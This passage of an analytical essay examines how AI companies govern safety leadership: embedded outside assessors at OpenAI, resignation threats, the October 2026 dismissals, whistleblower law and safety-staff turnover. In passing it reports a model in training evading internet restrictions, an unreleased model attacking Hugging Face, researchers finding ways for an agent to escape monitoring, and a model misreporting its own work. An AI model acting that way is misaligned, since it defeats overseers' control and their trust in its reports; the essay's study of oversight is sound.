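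Gyges wrote in September, before the two reviews of the August report. Those reviews make the charge of friendliness harder to sustain, because a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to say publicly that the company may have missed its own warning threshold. A sceptic could answer that METR criticises the evidence each time and then endorses the conclusion, which is the kind of criticism that does Anthropic the least harm. The reviews alone can't settle this, because METR would have written the same thing if the risk really was low. The point about revocable access is much stronger, since it would hold even if nobody at METR knew anyone at Anthropic.

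### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI too. The pilot OpenAI announced on 16 November is narrower. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies what goes on inside models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will review the company's tests for deception and similar faults.

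METR's part is a particularly good test of the safety staff, because METR looks for what they overlooked. An earlier exercise gives some reason to expect results. Earlier in the year, a researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found several ways for an agent to escape it, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, though the attack on Hugging Face may have been a bigger reason for the change than the researchers' findings.

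Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms for an outside review. Transluce staff have six weeks on site from early December, with access to a handful of models, their raw reasoning, some internal evaluations and safety case documents. Transluce describes this access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

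If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, the dispute goes to a contact at OpenAI, and then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also go to the committee directly. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This last restriction is serious because the model behind the Hugging Face attack was unreleased.

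But the committee will get the complete findings, which may be more useful to its part-time directors than the published version is to the public.

Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz (2026) quoted at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, suggest that an assessor would find it difficult to reveal that management had overruled the head of safety. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. So a head of safety could tell Apollo about an override, and the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm an unspecified statement. The four assessments test the safety staff's technical work. They don't cover who made which decisions or whether management listens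 to those staff.

Critics focused on these limits. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who have something awkward to say. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz thought the pilot fell short of Altman's promise but welcomed it because OpenAI had started it voluntarily.

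OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is one of seven principles it set out in September, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is standard practice for security holes, where publishing at once would be reckless. It makes less sense if assessors find, for example, that the safety team had too little time to test a model, because keeping that quiet for a few months protects only the company.

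Unlike these arrangements, the Illinois audits will be compulsory. From 2028, a large developer will have to give its auditor access to all the necessary materials and can't withdraw it after an embarrassing report. But the auditor will mainly check whether the company complies with its own framework, which is a narrower question than METR's. A company can comply fully while its models are dangerous, and an auditor who is good at checking compliance may not be able to recognize the danger.

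## Being overruled: internal dissent, resignation and dismissal

Auditors and outside assessors usually get involved after a decision has been made, so when a chief executive overrides a safety leader, a lot depends on what the leader does next. The economist Albert Hirschman described how people respond when an organisation they work for or buy from gets worse in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that stops people from leaving at once and so gives their complaints time to work.

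At Cedar, the invented company with the leaky filter, the chief executive has refused the safety leader's request for three more weeks and will release the model on Thursday. The leader can accept the decision and help make the release as safe as possible. They can put their dissent on record, as NASA's chief engineer and safety chief did before *Discovery* flew in 2006, or take the matter to the board. They can also go to a regulator or a journalist, or resign. Accepting the decision preserves the leader's access to the next model but does not stop this release. Going to a journalist might stop it, but would probably end the leader's time at Cedar.

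Hirschman noticed that the people who care most about quality often leave first. When trucks began to compete with Nigeria's railways, the customers who would have complained loudest switched to trucks, and the railways went on running badly. An AI company is in a similar position if its most worried safety staff can easily find work at a competitor.

Hirschman also saw that some kinds of exit are incomplete. A safety leader who resigns, unlike a passenger who stops using a railway, still lives in a world with the company's models. He thought incomplete exit gave people a reason to stay longer than they otherwise would and, if they left, to keep pushing for change from outside.

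He observed that when officials in the Johnson administration doubted the Vietnam War, their colleagues gave them an accepted role as in-house critics. The doubters could feel that they had done their duty, and everyone else could discount their views as predictable. A head of safety has this role from the first day. The chief executive expects the head of safety to ask for more time before every launch, so the request is easy to ignore on the one occasion when the head of safety is truly alarmed.

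### The threat to resign

A leader who is truly alarmed can show it by threatening to go. Suppose Cedar's chief executive cares only about the company's interests. The threat then works only if

p × D > G

where p is the chance that the leader will go if overruled, D is what the departure would cost the company, and G is what the company gains by proceeding. D includes the search for a successor, the colleagues who follow, the bad publicity and the questions from regulators and investors. G is the gain as management sees it, after subtracting any harm it expects.

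If a three-week delay would cost Cedar $30 million and losing the safety leader would cost it $100 million, the chief executive should give way when the chance of a resignation is above 30%. The chief executive therefore has to guess whether the leader would actually resign.

The doubt is reasonable, because resigning won't bring back a released model and the leader gives up any say over later ones. Suppose Cedar will plan one disastrous release in the next few years. The present leader would have an 80% chance of stopping it and a successor 30%, so leaving makes that disaster 50 percentage points more likely. The leader thinks Thursday's release has a 10% chance of ending equally badly. A leader who would carry out the threat should then make it only if it has at least an 83% chance of working (50 divided by 60). A leader who bluffs and then stays loses nothing this week, but nobody will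 believe the next threat.

Losing a leader with a lot of influence would hurt the company, but these leaders have the most to lose by resigning, so their threats to resign are hard to believe. Sidelined leaders may well resign because they have little influence to give up, but the company can manage without them.

| Leader | Chance of leaving | Cost of the departure | Expected cost to Cedar | Does Cedar give up $30 million? |
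|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influential | 10% | $100 million | $10 million | No |
| Sidelined | 80% | $15 million | $12 million | No |
| Influential, with a good offer elsewhere | 40% | $100 million | $40 million | Yes |

The offer in the last row helps because the leader could go on influencing AI from another company. Microsoft's job offers did the same for the OpenAI staff whose threat to quit brought Altman back in 2023, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* recounts. But many of those staff threatened to leave together, and a single safety leader can't hurt the company as much by leaving unless many colleagues would go too.

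The formula leaves out one reason to refuse and one reason to give way. A chief executive who gives way once may face the same threat before every launch, and could refuse for that reason even when refusing is expensive. But the threat is also evidence that the filter matters, since someone prepared to give up a very well-paid job over it presumably thinks it does. A chief executive who takes this seriously may decide that the release was worth less than $30 million after all.

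Repeated departures can weaken the threat to resign. By the fourth, the company has a routine for replacing people, the colleagues most likely to follow have already left, and reporters have written similar stories before. If each departure costs Cedar 40% less than the one before, the cost falls from $100 million to $60 million, then $36 million, then about $22 million. The fourth leader can't win an argument over $30 million, even if certain to resign when overruled, because the resignation would cost Cedar less than that.

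There are signs that the public does get used to public resignations. Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers, besides Sutskever and Leike, who had left OpenAI by that August. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people "loud quitting" at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. One objected to advertisements in ChatGPT, which have little to do with catastrophic risk, but a casual reader would probably group all four together. 秦 reported that when David Robinson left OpenAI that autumn, some commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that such announcements now appeared every two weeks.

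Commenters may get bored with repeated resignations, but their boredom doesn't hurt the company, and the departures may still add up. A regulator or an investor could ignore one resignation and start asking questions after the fourth, particularly if the company is about to sell shares to the public. Whether the threat of resignation gets weaker or stronger with use depends on whether anyone with power over the company is keeping track of the departures.

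### Two resignations from OpenAI

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, announced his resignation on 14 May 2024, according to the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. That Friday he wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities and that the dispute had finally reached a "breaking point", Fortune (2024) reported. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power (quoted in Lawfare). Altman replied on X that Leike was right and that "we have a lot more to do".

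Leike resigned after losing a long argument about priorities and resources. Within days OpenAI was splitting up the team he had wanted more chips for, as Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the team, noted in *Openness on OpenAI*. A company can rank safety below products and still take it seriously, and OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee later that month, so Lawfare's article went too far in concluding that OpenAI had probably stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. But there is little sign that Leike's resignation led OpenAI to give safety a higher priority.

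Leike joined Anthropic before the end of May, so by leaving OpenAI he gave up influence over one company and gained some over another. This should have made a threat to leave more believable and more damaging for OpenAI to ignore, but it isn't publicly known whether he made one.

David Robinson's resignation was different because, as far as anyone has reported, nobody had overruled him on a particular decision. Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework. On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published his essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), he argued that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation.

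Robinson criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's term for releasing systems and improving the safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the models do. One of his examples was the September incident in which a model in training got past its internet restrictions. According to 秦's account of the essay, the monitoring system alerted staff but did not automatically shut the model down, although OpenAI had designed it to.

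He also complained that in three and a half years at OpenAI he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely", running reactors or keeping the financial system stable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's report. This fits the company's advertisement for a head of preparedness, which asked for almost no such experience. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026).

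"Perhaps I should have stayed and fought," Robinson wrote, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". Hirschman's loyal employee stays and argues, which takes time. If a company is always a few weeks from its next launch, its employees may never find time to raise concerns about the culture, and its managers may never have to overrule them. Robinson concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside.

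An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Pusateri added that the company was strengthening security in its test environments, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring. The claim about pausing has some support, since OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra five days before the essay appeared. But an occasional pause is compatible with a culture of trial and error, and may even be part of one. Pusateri did not address the complaint about staffing.

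Some readers attacked Robinson's motives instead, arguing that people at AI companies develop moral objections once they have made their money. He had acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but wrote that "the decision to speak out is mine alone." The suspicion is understandable, but it would apply to almost anyone in his position. Employees who need their salary can rarely afford to resign and criticise their employer, so most of those who do will be fairly rich, whether or not their criticism is right.

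### The dismissals of October 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The exact date of the dismissals is not public. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang had co-led the company's safety-case programme.

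OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The researchers published a four-page letter on 8 October. The next day, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). A spokesperson also described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

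OpenAI has not published a separate ground for each person. Korbak and Wang have described what the company told them.

| Person | Ground for dismissal | The employee's reply | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | OpenAI: "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" | They followed the working norms of the time | Which policies, and what information |
| Korbak | By his account: how he communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" | What he told METR, and whether a written rule forbade it |
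| Wang | By her account: opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting; she had asked for its removal and reported the mistake "within minutes" | Whether company records confirm this |
| Balesni | None made public | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed | What he shared, and who approved it |
| All three, on motive | OpenAI: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns" | Balesni: they put safety above OpenAI's near-term interests | Whether OpenAI would have fired others for the same conduct |

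The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Korbak and colleagues write in their letter that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If so, Korbak could have acted in good faith and still have broken a week-old rule. The three also deny leaking to The Information, which had reported concerns that OpenAI's newest models were harder to monitor. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and write that OpenAI never raised it with them. Neither claim is easy to check while OpenAI keeps its findings private.

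It seems unlikely that public support for a slowdown was enough to get someone fired. All three had posted publicly in September in favour of slowing down or about safety concerns, and Wang coined the word "pacing" for the idea. But 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and nobody has reported that the company punished the rest of them. It is harder to rule out that OpenAI retaliated by enforcing its information rules selectively. Companies often tolerate small breaches of such rules, and a company that wants to get rid of someone can stop tolerating theirs. Outsiders don't have the information to tell whether OpenAI would have dismissed a salesperson who had been as careless with a customer.

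Korbak also wrote that he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with "OpenAI's head of safety", a title the company had used in August for Saachi Jain. This is a reason not to assume that management fires safety staff over their leader's objections. Jain may have made the decision, agreed with it, or only had the job of announcing it.

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, took a position between the two sides. By 秦's account, he didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose technical secrets without limit, but he thought the public needed to know what type of information was involved to judge whether such a damaging step was justified. This seems right, because giving a competitor the design of a model is different from telling an invited evaluator slightly more than the company wanted.

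The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend much on who is right. An employee who knows that OpenAI fired three colleagues over sensitive information, but not which information, has to avoid anything that might count as sensitive. Wang told the remaining staff that "you could be next, without being told why". The letter asks for written rules on working with outside safety organisations, and a research leader at OpenAI wrote in an internal memo that the company agreed with the letter's recommendations. One fear behind the letter, that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR, has not come true, since METR is part of the embedded assessments that began in November. No outside review of the dismissals is known.

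### Protection for people who object

Several rules now protect people at AI companies who raise concerns, but most were written for reports of misconduct, and a safety leader who has been overruled usually has none to report. At Cedar, the chief executive listened to the safety leader, weighed the risk and made a decision that may have been legal.

Resignation used to be a much weaker threat at OpenAI than it is now. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbade them to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, declined to sign even though the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. The agreements lowered both p and D, because employees risked a large financial loss if they left without signing, and a silent departure did OpenAI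 very little harm.

Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms in the same week that Leike resigned. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released them from the agreements, except where the obligation was mutual. A former safety leader can now say publicly that a launch was reckless, even if nobody broke a law. But the change helps only those who have left, and their remaining duties of confidentiality may prevent them from publishing the test results behind their opinion.

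California's SB 53 gives whistleblower protection to current employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Under California's *Labor Code section 1107*, these incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises the definition of covered employees as unclear, although any sensible reading would include a head of safety.

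A company may not punish such an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe this, but doesn't have to show that the company broke any law. The act therefore covers some disagreements over the risks of lawful conduct, and an ordinary memo to the chief executive can qualify. If the employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

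"Catastrophic" means roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Cedar's leader, who worries about pathogens, could probably meet that threshold, but someone who objected to a model like GPT-6.1 Astra because it misreported its own work to customers probably couldn't. The listed recipients don't include independent evaluators such as METR, and the act doesn't protect evaluators themselves, so it would have been of limited use to Korbak.

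Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the company must give the employee monthly updates and send its officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses. This gives safety leaders a way to get an objection to the board without the chief executive's help, which they otherwise lack. The channel works better for junior staff, though. Everyone at Cedar would know who had written an anonymous report about the filter, and a quarterly summary would come too late to stop a release on Thursday.

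Anthropic's policy on noncompliance and retaliation covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees and directors can use it, and apparently so can research partners and evaluation organisations, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after that year's scandals, but Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had not published theirs in full by December 2025.

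Because the Responsible Scaling Policy is mostly a company rule, Anthropic's protection covers many things that are legal, but not unwise decisions that followed the rules. If Anthropic's chief executive released a model without a joint approval that the policy required, the Responsible Scaling Officer could report a breach. If the two argued for a week and the officer reluctantly signed, there would be no breach to report. The officer also normally receives the reports, which suits other employees but not an officer who needs to make one.

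Employees who report a concern internally let the company know whom to blame, whatever its written policy. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission showing that whistleblowers had first reported internally in 75% of successful cases in 2021 and in 95% of documented cases of retaliation. The gap between the percentages doesn't measure the danger of internal reporting, because they describe different groups and a company can only retaliate against whistleblowers it knows about. Still, a safety leader shouldn't assume that reporting internally is the safe option.

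### Protected tenure

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a data protection officer may disagree with management about a lawful plan and keep the job. Many organisations must appoint one to advise them on privacy and monitor whether they follow the law. Article 38 requires the organisation to give the officer enough resources and let them report directly to the highest level of management. The organisation may not tell the officer how to advise or monitor, or dismiss or penalise them for doing so.

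The officer has no veto. European regulators illustrated the rule in 2017 guidance with an officer who considers a planned use of data very risky and recommends a formal assessment, which the company thinks unnecessary. The company may go ahead, but it may not dismiss the officer for the advice. The regulators also counted a blocked promotion or a denied benefit as a penalty. The situation at Cedar is almost exactly the same, except that it concerns a model instead of data.

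Two German cases tested how far the protection goes. Leistritz, a manufacturer, made the head of its legal team its data protection officer, then dismissed her less than six months later, in July 2018, because it was reorganising and planned to outsource both jobs. Article 38 might not have helped her, since the company's stated reason had nothing to do with how she did the job. German law goes further and allows companies to dismiss such an officer only for just cause. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country may offer this extra protection, provided that companies can still remove an officer who lacks the necessary qualities or fails to do the work properly. The German courts held her dismissal invalid.

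An AI company could escape a rule like Article 38 in the same way, by abolishing the post. OpenAI left itself without a head of preparedness in the summer of 2026, and there is no evidence that it wanted to silence Dylan Scandinaro. But a company that wanted to silence somebody could also call the removal of the post a reorganisation, and only protection like Germany's would force it to prove more.

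The second case shows that a protected officer can still be removed. At X-FAB Dresden, a chipmaker, one employee was both data protection officer and chair of the works council, which represents the staff. The company removed him as data protection officer, arguing that the two roles conflicted. In 2023 the Court of Justice again accepted the German rule, and added that an officer may not also decide why and how the organisation processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then found the two roles incompatible and upheld the removal. By the same reasoning, a protected safety leader shouldn't also decide how the company trains its models, because they would be reviewing their own choices. OpenAI's vice president of research and safety would probably not meet that standard.

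Critics of protected tenure point out that it also shields poor performers. The court's answer in Leistritz was that a company must be able to remove an officer who can't do the job. That works in principle, but a safety leader's incompetence is hard to prove. A leader who misses dangers may look competent until one of them occurs, and needless caution may never be noticed. The field also changes so quickly that someone well qualified in January could be unqualified by December without having done anything wrong.

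A rough calculation with invented figures suggests that the objection is serious. Suppose one safety leader in five is poor, and protection keeps each of those in post a year longer. That adds an average of 2.4 months of poor leadership per appointment. Suppose also that without protection, one good leader in ten would lose the job over an objection, and the post would then stand empty for ten months, about as long as OpenAI's did in 2025. Protection would then prevent an average of only 0.8 months of vacancy per appointment. On these figures, protection does more harm than good if it only saves good leaders from dismissal. The objections that other leaders make because they no longer fear for their jobs would have to make up the difference.

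A company could make dissent less risky for a safety leader by appointing them for a fixed term of perhaps three years. The board could end the term early if it gave written reasons, but the chief executive could not. A short term would offer little protection. For example, a ban on dismissing members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would achieve little, because management could wait for their one-year terms to end.

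Protected tenure might not have saved the jobs of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October. A rule protecting only the head of safety would not have covered them, and mishandling sensitive information can be just cause for dismissal anywhere. But under a German-style rule that covered senior safety staff, OpenAI would have had to tell a court what information they had allegedly mishandled and which policy applied, and the three would have had a chance to answer.

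## Turnover: what is lost and what departures show

Turnover in safety leadership is the loss or replacement of the people who hold those posts. It takes four forms: resignation, dismissal, reassignment to another job at the same company, and abolition of the post, whatever happens to the person who held it.

OpenAI's three heads of preparedness all stayed at the company when they left the post, though news reports tend to call such moves departures. Aleksander Madry and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took other jobs there, and Dylan Scandinaro now works on the safety of AI systems that speed up the development of their own successors, according to Fame Systems, an IT company that relayed the Financial Times' report. A count of only resignations and dismissals would therefore show no turnover in this post.

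### How long the heads of preparedness lasted

Few of the dates are exact, so the table gives the shortest and longest periods they allow. "Late 2023", for example, could mean any day from October to December. Candela wrote in mid-April 2025 that he had changed jobs three weeks earlier, which puts his last day around 24 March.

| Holder | From | To | Months | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | Late 2023 | July 2024 | 6 to 10 | Reassignment |
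| Candela | July 2024 | About 24 March 2025 | 8 to 9 | Reassignment, apparently by choice |
| Nobody | About 24 March 2025 | February 2026 | 10 to 11 | |
| Scandinaro | February 2026 | Between 11 July and 18 August 2026 | 4 to 7 | Reassignment, possibly with abolition of the post |
| Nobody known | July or August 2026 | Early December 2026 | 4 to 5 | |

The three heads lasted a little over seven months on average, using the midpoint of each range. The post has had no known holder for about 15 of the 37 months since OpenAI created it, or 40%. If OpenAI abolished the post in the summer of 2026, the months since then don't count as a vacancy, but even before that the post was empty for a third of the time.

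Chief information security officers, who like safety leaders have to deliver unwelcome news about other people's products, are known for short tenures. A 2020 survey by the internet company Nominet put their average tenure at 26 months. No figure for chief risk or compliance officers is as well known.

The comparison is a bit unfair to OpenAI, because the post is only three years old, so nobody could have held it for four, and three people is a tiny sample. But one person could have held it for all three years. Seven months also looks short by OpenAI's own standards, since by Stan's count Johannes Heidecke was head of safety systems for two years.

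### Anthropic and the other companies

Anthropic's best-documented handover went much more smoothly. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company named Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, as its new Responsible Scaling Officer. He succeeded Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who had held the post for about a year and stayed on as chief technology officer. The company also advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the teams involved. If Kaplan still holds the post, which is unconfirmed, he has had it for almost 26 months.

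The handover was easier because both men had other senior jobs at the company. Kaplan could ask McCandlish why he had done something, and McCandlish kept his other job. But a chief science officer has a large stake in research, so this arrangement raises the same worry about independence as OpenAI's merger of safety and research.

Keeping the same person in a post also doesn't guarantee stable rules. In February 2026, sixteen months after Kaplan's appointment, Anthropic loosened its main safety promise in version 3.0 of the policy. OpenAI went through a vacancy and appointed a new head of preparedness under a framework that hadn't changed since April 2025. Someone tracking only personnel would have worried about OpenAI and missed the policy change at Anthropic.

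Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic the same month got more attention than Kaplan's appointment. Sharma had joined in August 2023 and led the Safeguards Research team, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. In his letter, he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The headline attributes his departure to values and risk, but he gave no reason for leaving in the letter and referred to Anthropic only vaguely, as CNN (2026) noted. Anthropic said Sharma was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards, so we can learn little about the Responsible Scaling Officer's post from his resignation.

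Two co-founders of xAI quit within 24 hours that week, leaving half of its founders at the company. Elon Musk said xAI had reorganised to grow faster and had parted ways with some people, but CNN's account doesn't identify any of them as safety leaders. Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. The change could matter a great deal to whoever judges the company's models, but it isn't turnover in a safety post. Safety leaders' tenure at xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta can't be calculated because it is unconfirmed who holds such a post.

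The lack of news from those companies is weak evidence of stability. Reporters follow OpenAI closely enough to notice when its head of preparedness changes without an announcement, but they could easily miss a similar change at Meta. If two companies each lost ten safety staff in a year, and the press learned of nine departures at one and three at the other, the first would seem to have three times the turnover. Team size also distorts the comparison, since a company with twice as many safety staff will lose twice as many at the same rate.

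### What a departure can cost

Suppose Cedar's safety leader leaves a week after the dispute over the filter. The files show that testers got past it in 6 of 200 attempts. Nobody wrote down that one tester, a former microbiologist, made 20 of those attempts and accounted for all 6 successes. The filter failed 3% of the time overall, but 30% of the time against someone who knew the subject. The old leader knew this from talking to the testers, but the successor has only the files, sees the 3% figure, and reasonably turns to other work.

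Turnover can also make a company lose track of its promises. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but the company apparently didn't. Candela had helped prepare the framework but left the post before it was published. Turnover may have had nothing to do with the missing update, since OpenAI had a busy summer, but someone who remembers writing a promise is more likely to check whether it was kept.

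Outside evaluators need a contact who knows which requests are reasonable and how to get them approved. Tomek Korbak was METR's contact during its examination of the attack on Hugging Face, so his dismissal presumably meant METR had to start again with someone else.

A new leader also has less standing to object. Colleagues don't yet know whether to take the newcomer's warnings seriously, and the newcomer doesn't know whose support to get before a meeting. If we assume that it takes six months to build this trust and knowledge, Madry and Candela each had them in full for about two months, and Scandinaro never did. That makes roughly 4 months out of 37, or 11%. A leader who served 26 months would have had them for 20 months, or 77% of the time.

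The six-month figure is a guess, and a very good appointee might need only three. But on any plausible assumption, a head of preparedness who lasts seven months will be new to the job for much of that time.

### Research on turnover and performance

Most research in this area is about collective turnover, the rate at which people leave a group or company. Park and Shaw (2013), in *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance*, combined 110 samples and found a correlation of −0.15 between turnover and performance. The correlation was also −0.15 for voluntary departures, but only −0.01 for dismissals.

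This is a small effect. If all we know about a company is that its turnover is above the median, the chance that its performance is below the median rises from 50% to about 55% (assuming both are normally distributed). It is also a correlation, which may arise partly because people tend to leave companies that are already doing badly.

In *Alternative Conceptualizations of the Relationship Between Voluntary Turnover and Organizational Performance*, Shaw, Gupta and Delery (2005) found that increases in turnover hurt performance most when turnover was low. If safety teams are similar, the first few departures from a stable team do the most harm.

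The evidence on whether turnover harms safety is mixed. *Impact of Nursing Unit Turnover on Patient Outcomes in Hospitals* (Bae, Mark and Fried, 2010) found that nursing units in American hospitals with low turnover had fewer patient falls than units with no turnover. Perhaps newcomers notice hazards that everybody else has got used to. So it isn't obviously best for a safety post never to change hands.

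None of these studies is about a single executive at an AI company. They apply better to a group like OpenAI's AGI safety staff, which had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16 by August 2024, Fortune reported. OpenAI's total staff more than doubled between late 2023 and late 2024. By spring 2026 Zico Kolter counted about 200 people in safety work, so OpenAI had presumably hired many new ones, though he may have been including more kinds of work. New staff can replace the labour of the people who left, but not the knowledge those people never wrote down.

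### Do departures show that a company is unsafe?

People often reason from departures to danger roughly like this:

1. Safety leaders know more than outsiders about how well their company handles risk.
2. They would stay if they thought it handled risk well.
3. Several of them have left.

Therefore the company handles risk badly.

The second premise is false as it stands, because people often leave good employers. They also stay at companies that worry them. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at over 10%, and that the company had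 no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern among employees increases with seniority.

Hubinger and Marks were still at Anthropic when they wrote this, so an outsider who assumed they stayed because they felt reassured would have been wrong. Nolan observed that Anthropic had largely avoided public rebukes from departing staff, but this doesn't show that its staff were comfortable.

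A safety leader's departure is still some evidence that a company is careless. Suppose a careless company loses its safety leader in 60% of years and a careful one in 40%. An outsider who starts out 50% confident that a company is careless should be 60% confident after one departure. Now suppose a careless company provokes a resignation with a detailed, checkable complaint in 10% of years, and a careful one in 2%. One such resignation should raise the outsider's confidence from 50% to 83%. Three departures without a known reason would raise it only to 77%, and only if they were independent, which departures during a single reorganisation are not.

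These figures are invented, but they suggest that finding out why one person left is more useful than counting five more departures. The table lists the usual explanations and the evidence that would favour each.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | The leader objected to specific decisions before leaving | Jan Leike |
| Better offer | The offer came first, and the leader had no dispute with management | None confirmed |
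| Burnout | The leader takes a break, and people in other stressful posts leave as quickly | None confirmed |
| General staff movement | Senior people outside safety leave at the same rate | OpenAI, summer 2026 |
| Normal reorganisation | The staff, budget and powers survive under another manager | OpenAI's preparedness work, in dispute |

The explanations can overlap. Leike had a long dispute with management and joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving. Some disputes are more about resources than safety. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, for example, described OpenAI researchers competing for computing credits and executives' approval.

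General staff movement explains a fair amount of the turnover at OpenAI in 2026. According to Fortune and Axios, at least seven senior people in products, science and sales left or said they would leave between April and August. Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, had returned to the company only five months before, so Scandinaro's short stay in the preparedness post wasn't unique. Four senior people in safety, ethics and the study of AI's future left in July and August.

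Seven senior people left OpenAI's commercial and product side and four left safety, but comparing the departure rates requires knowing how many people each group had to begin with. If there were 40 in commercial and product roles and 10 in safety, 18% of the first group left and 40% of the second. If there were 20 in each, the rates were 35% and 20%. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the two rates.

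OpenAI explained the change to its preparedness team as a way to integrate safety more deeply into development, Calcalist reported. If the specialists in biological and cyber risk still have as much staff, computing power and access to launch decisions as they did in June 2026, the change was an ordinary reorganisation. If they have noticeably less, OpenAI cut the function while keeping it in name. An auditor could check this in an afternoon by comparing the budgets and organisation charts from before and after the change.

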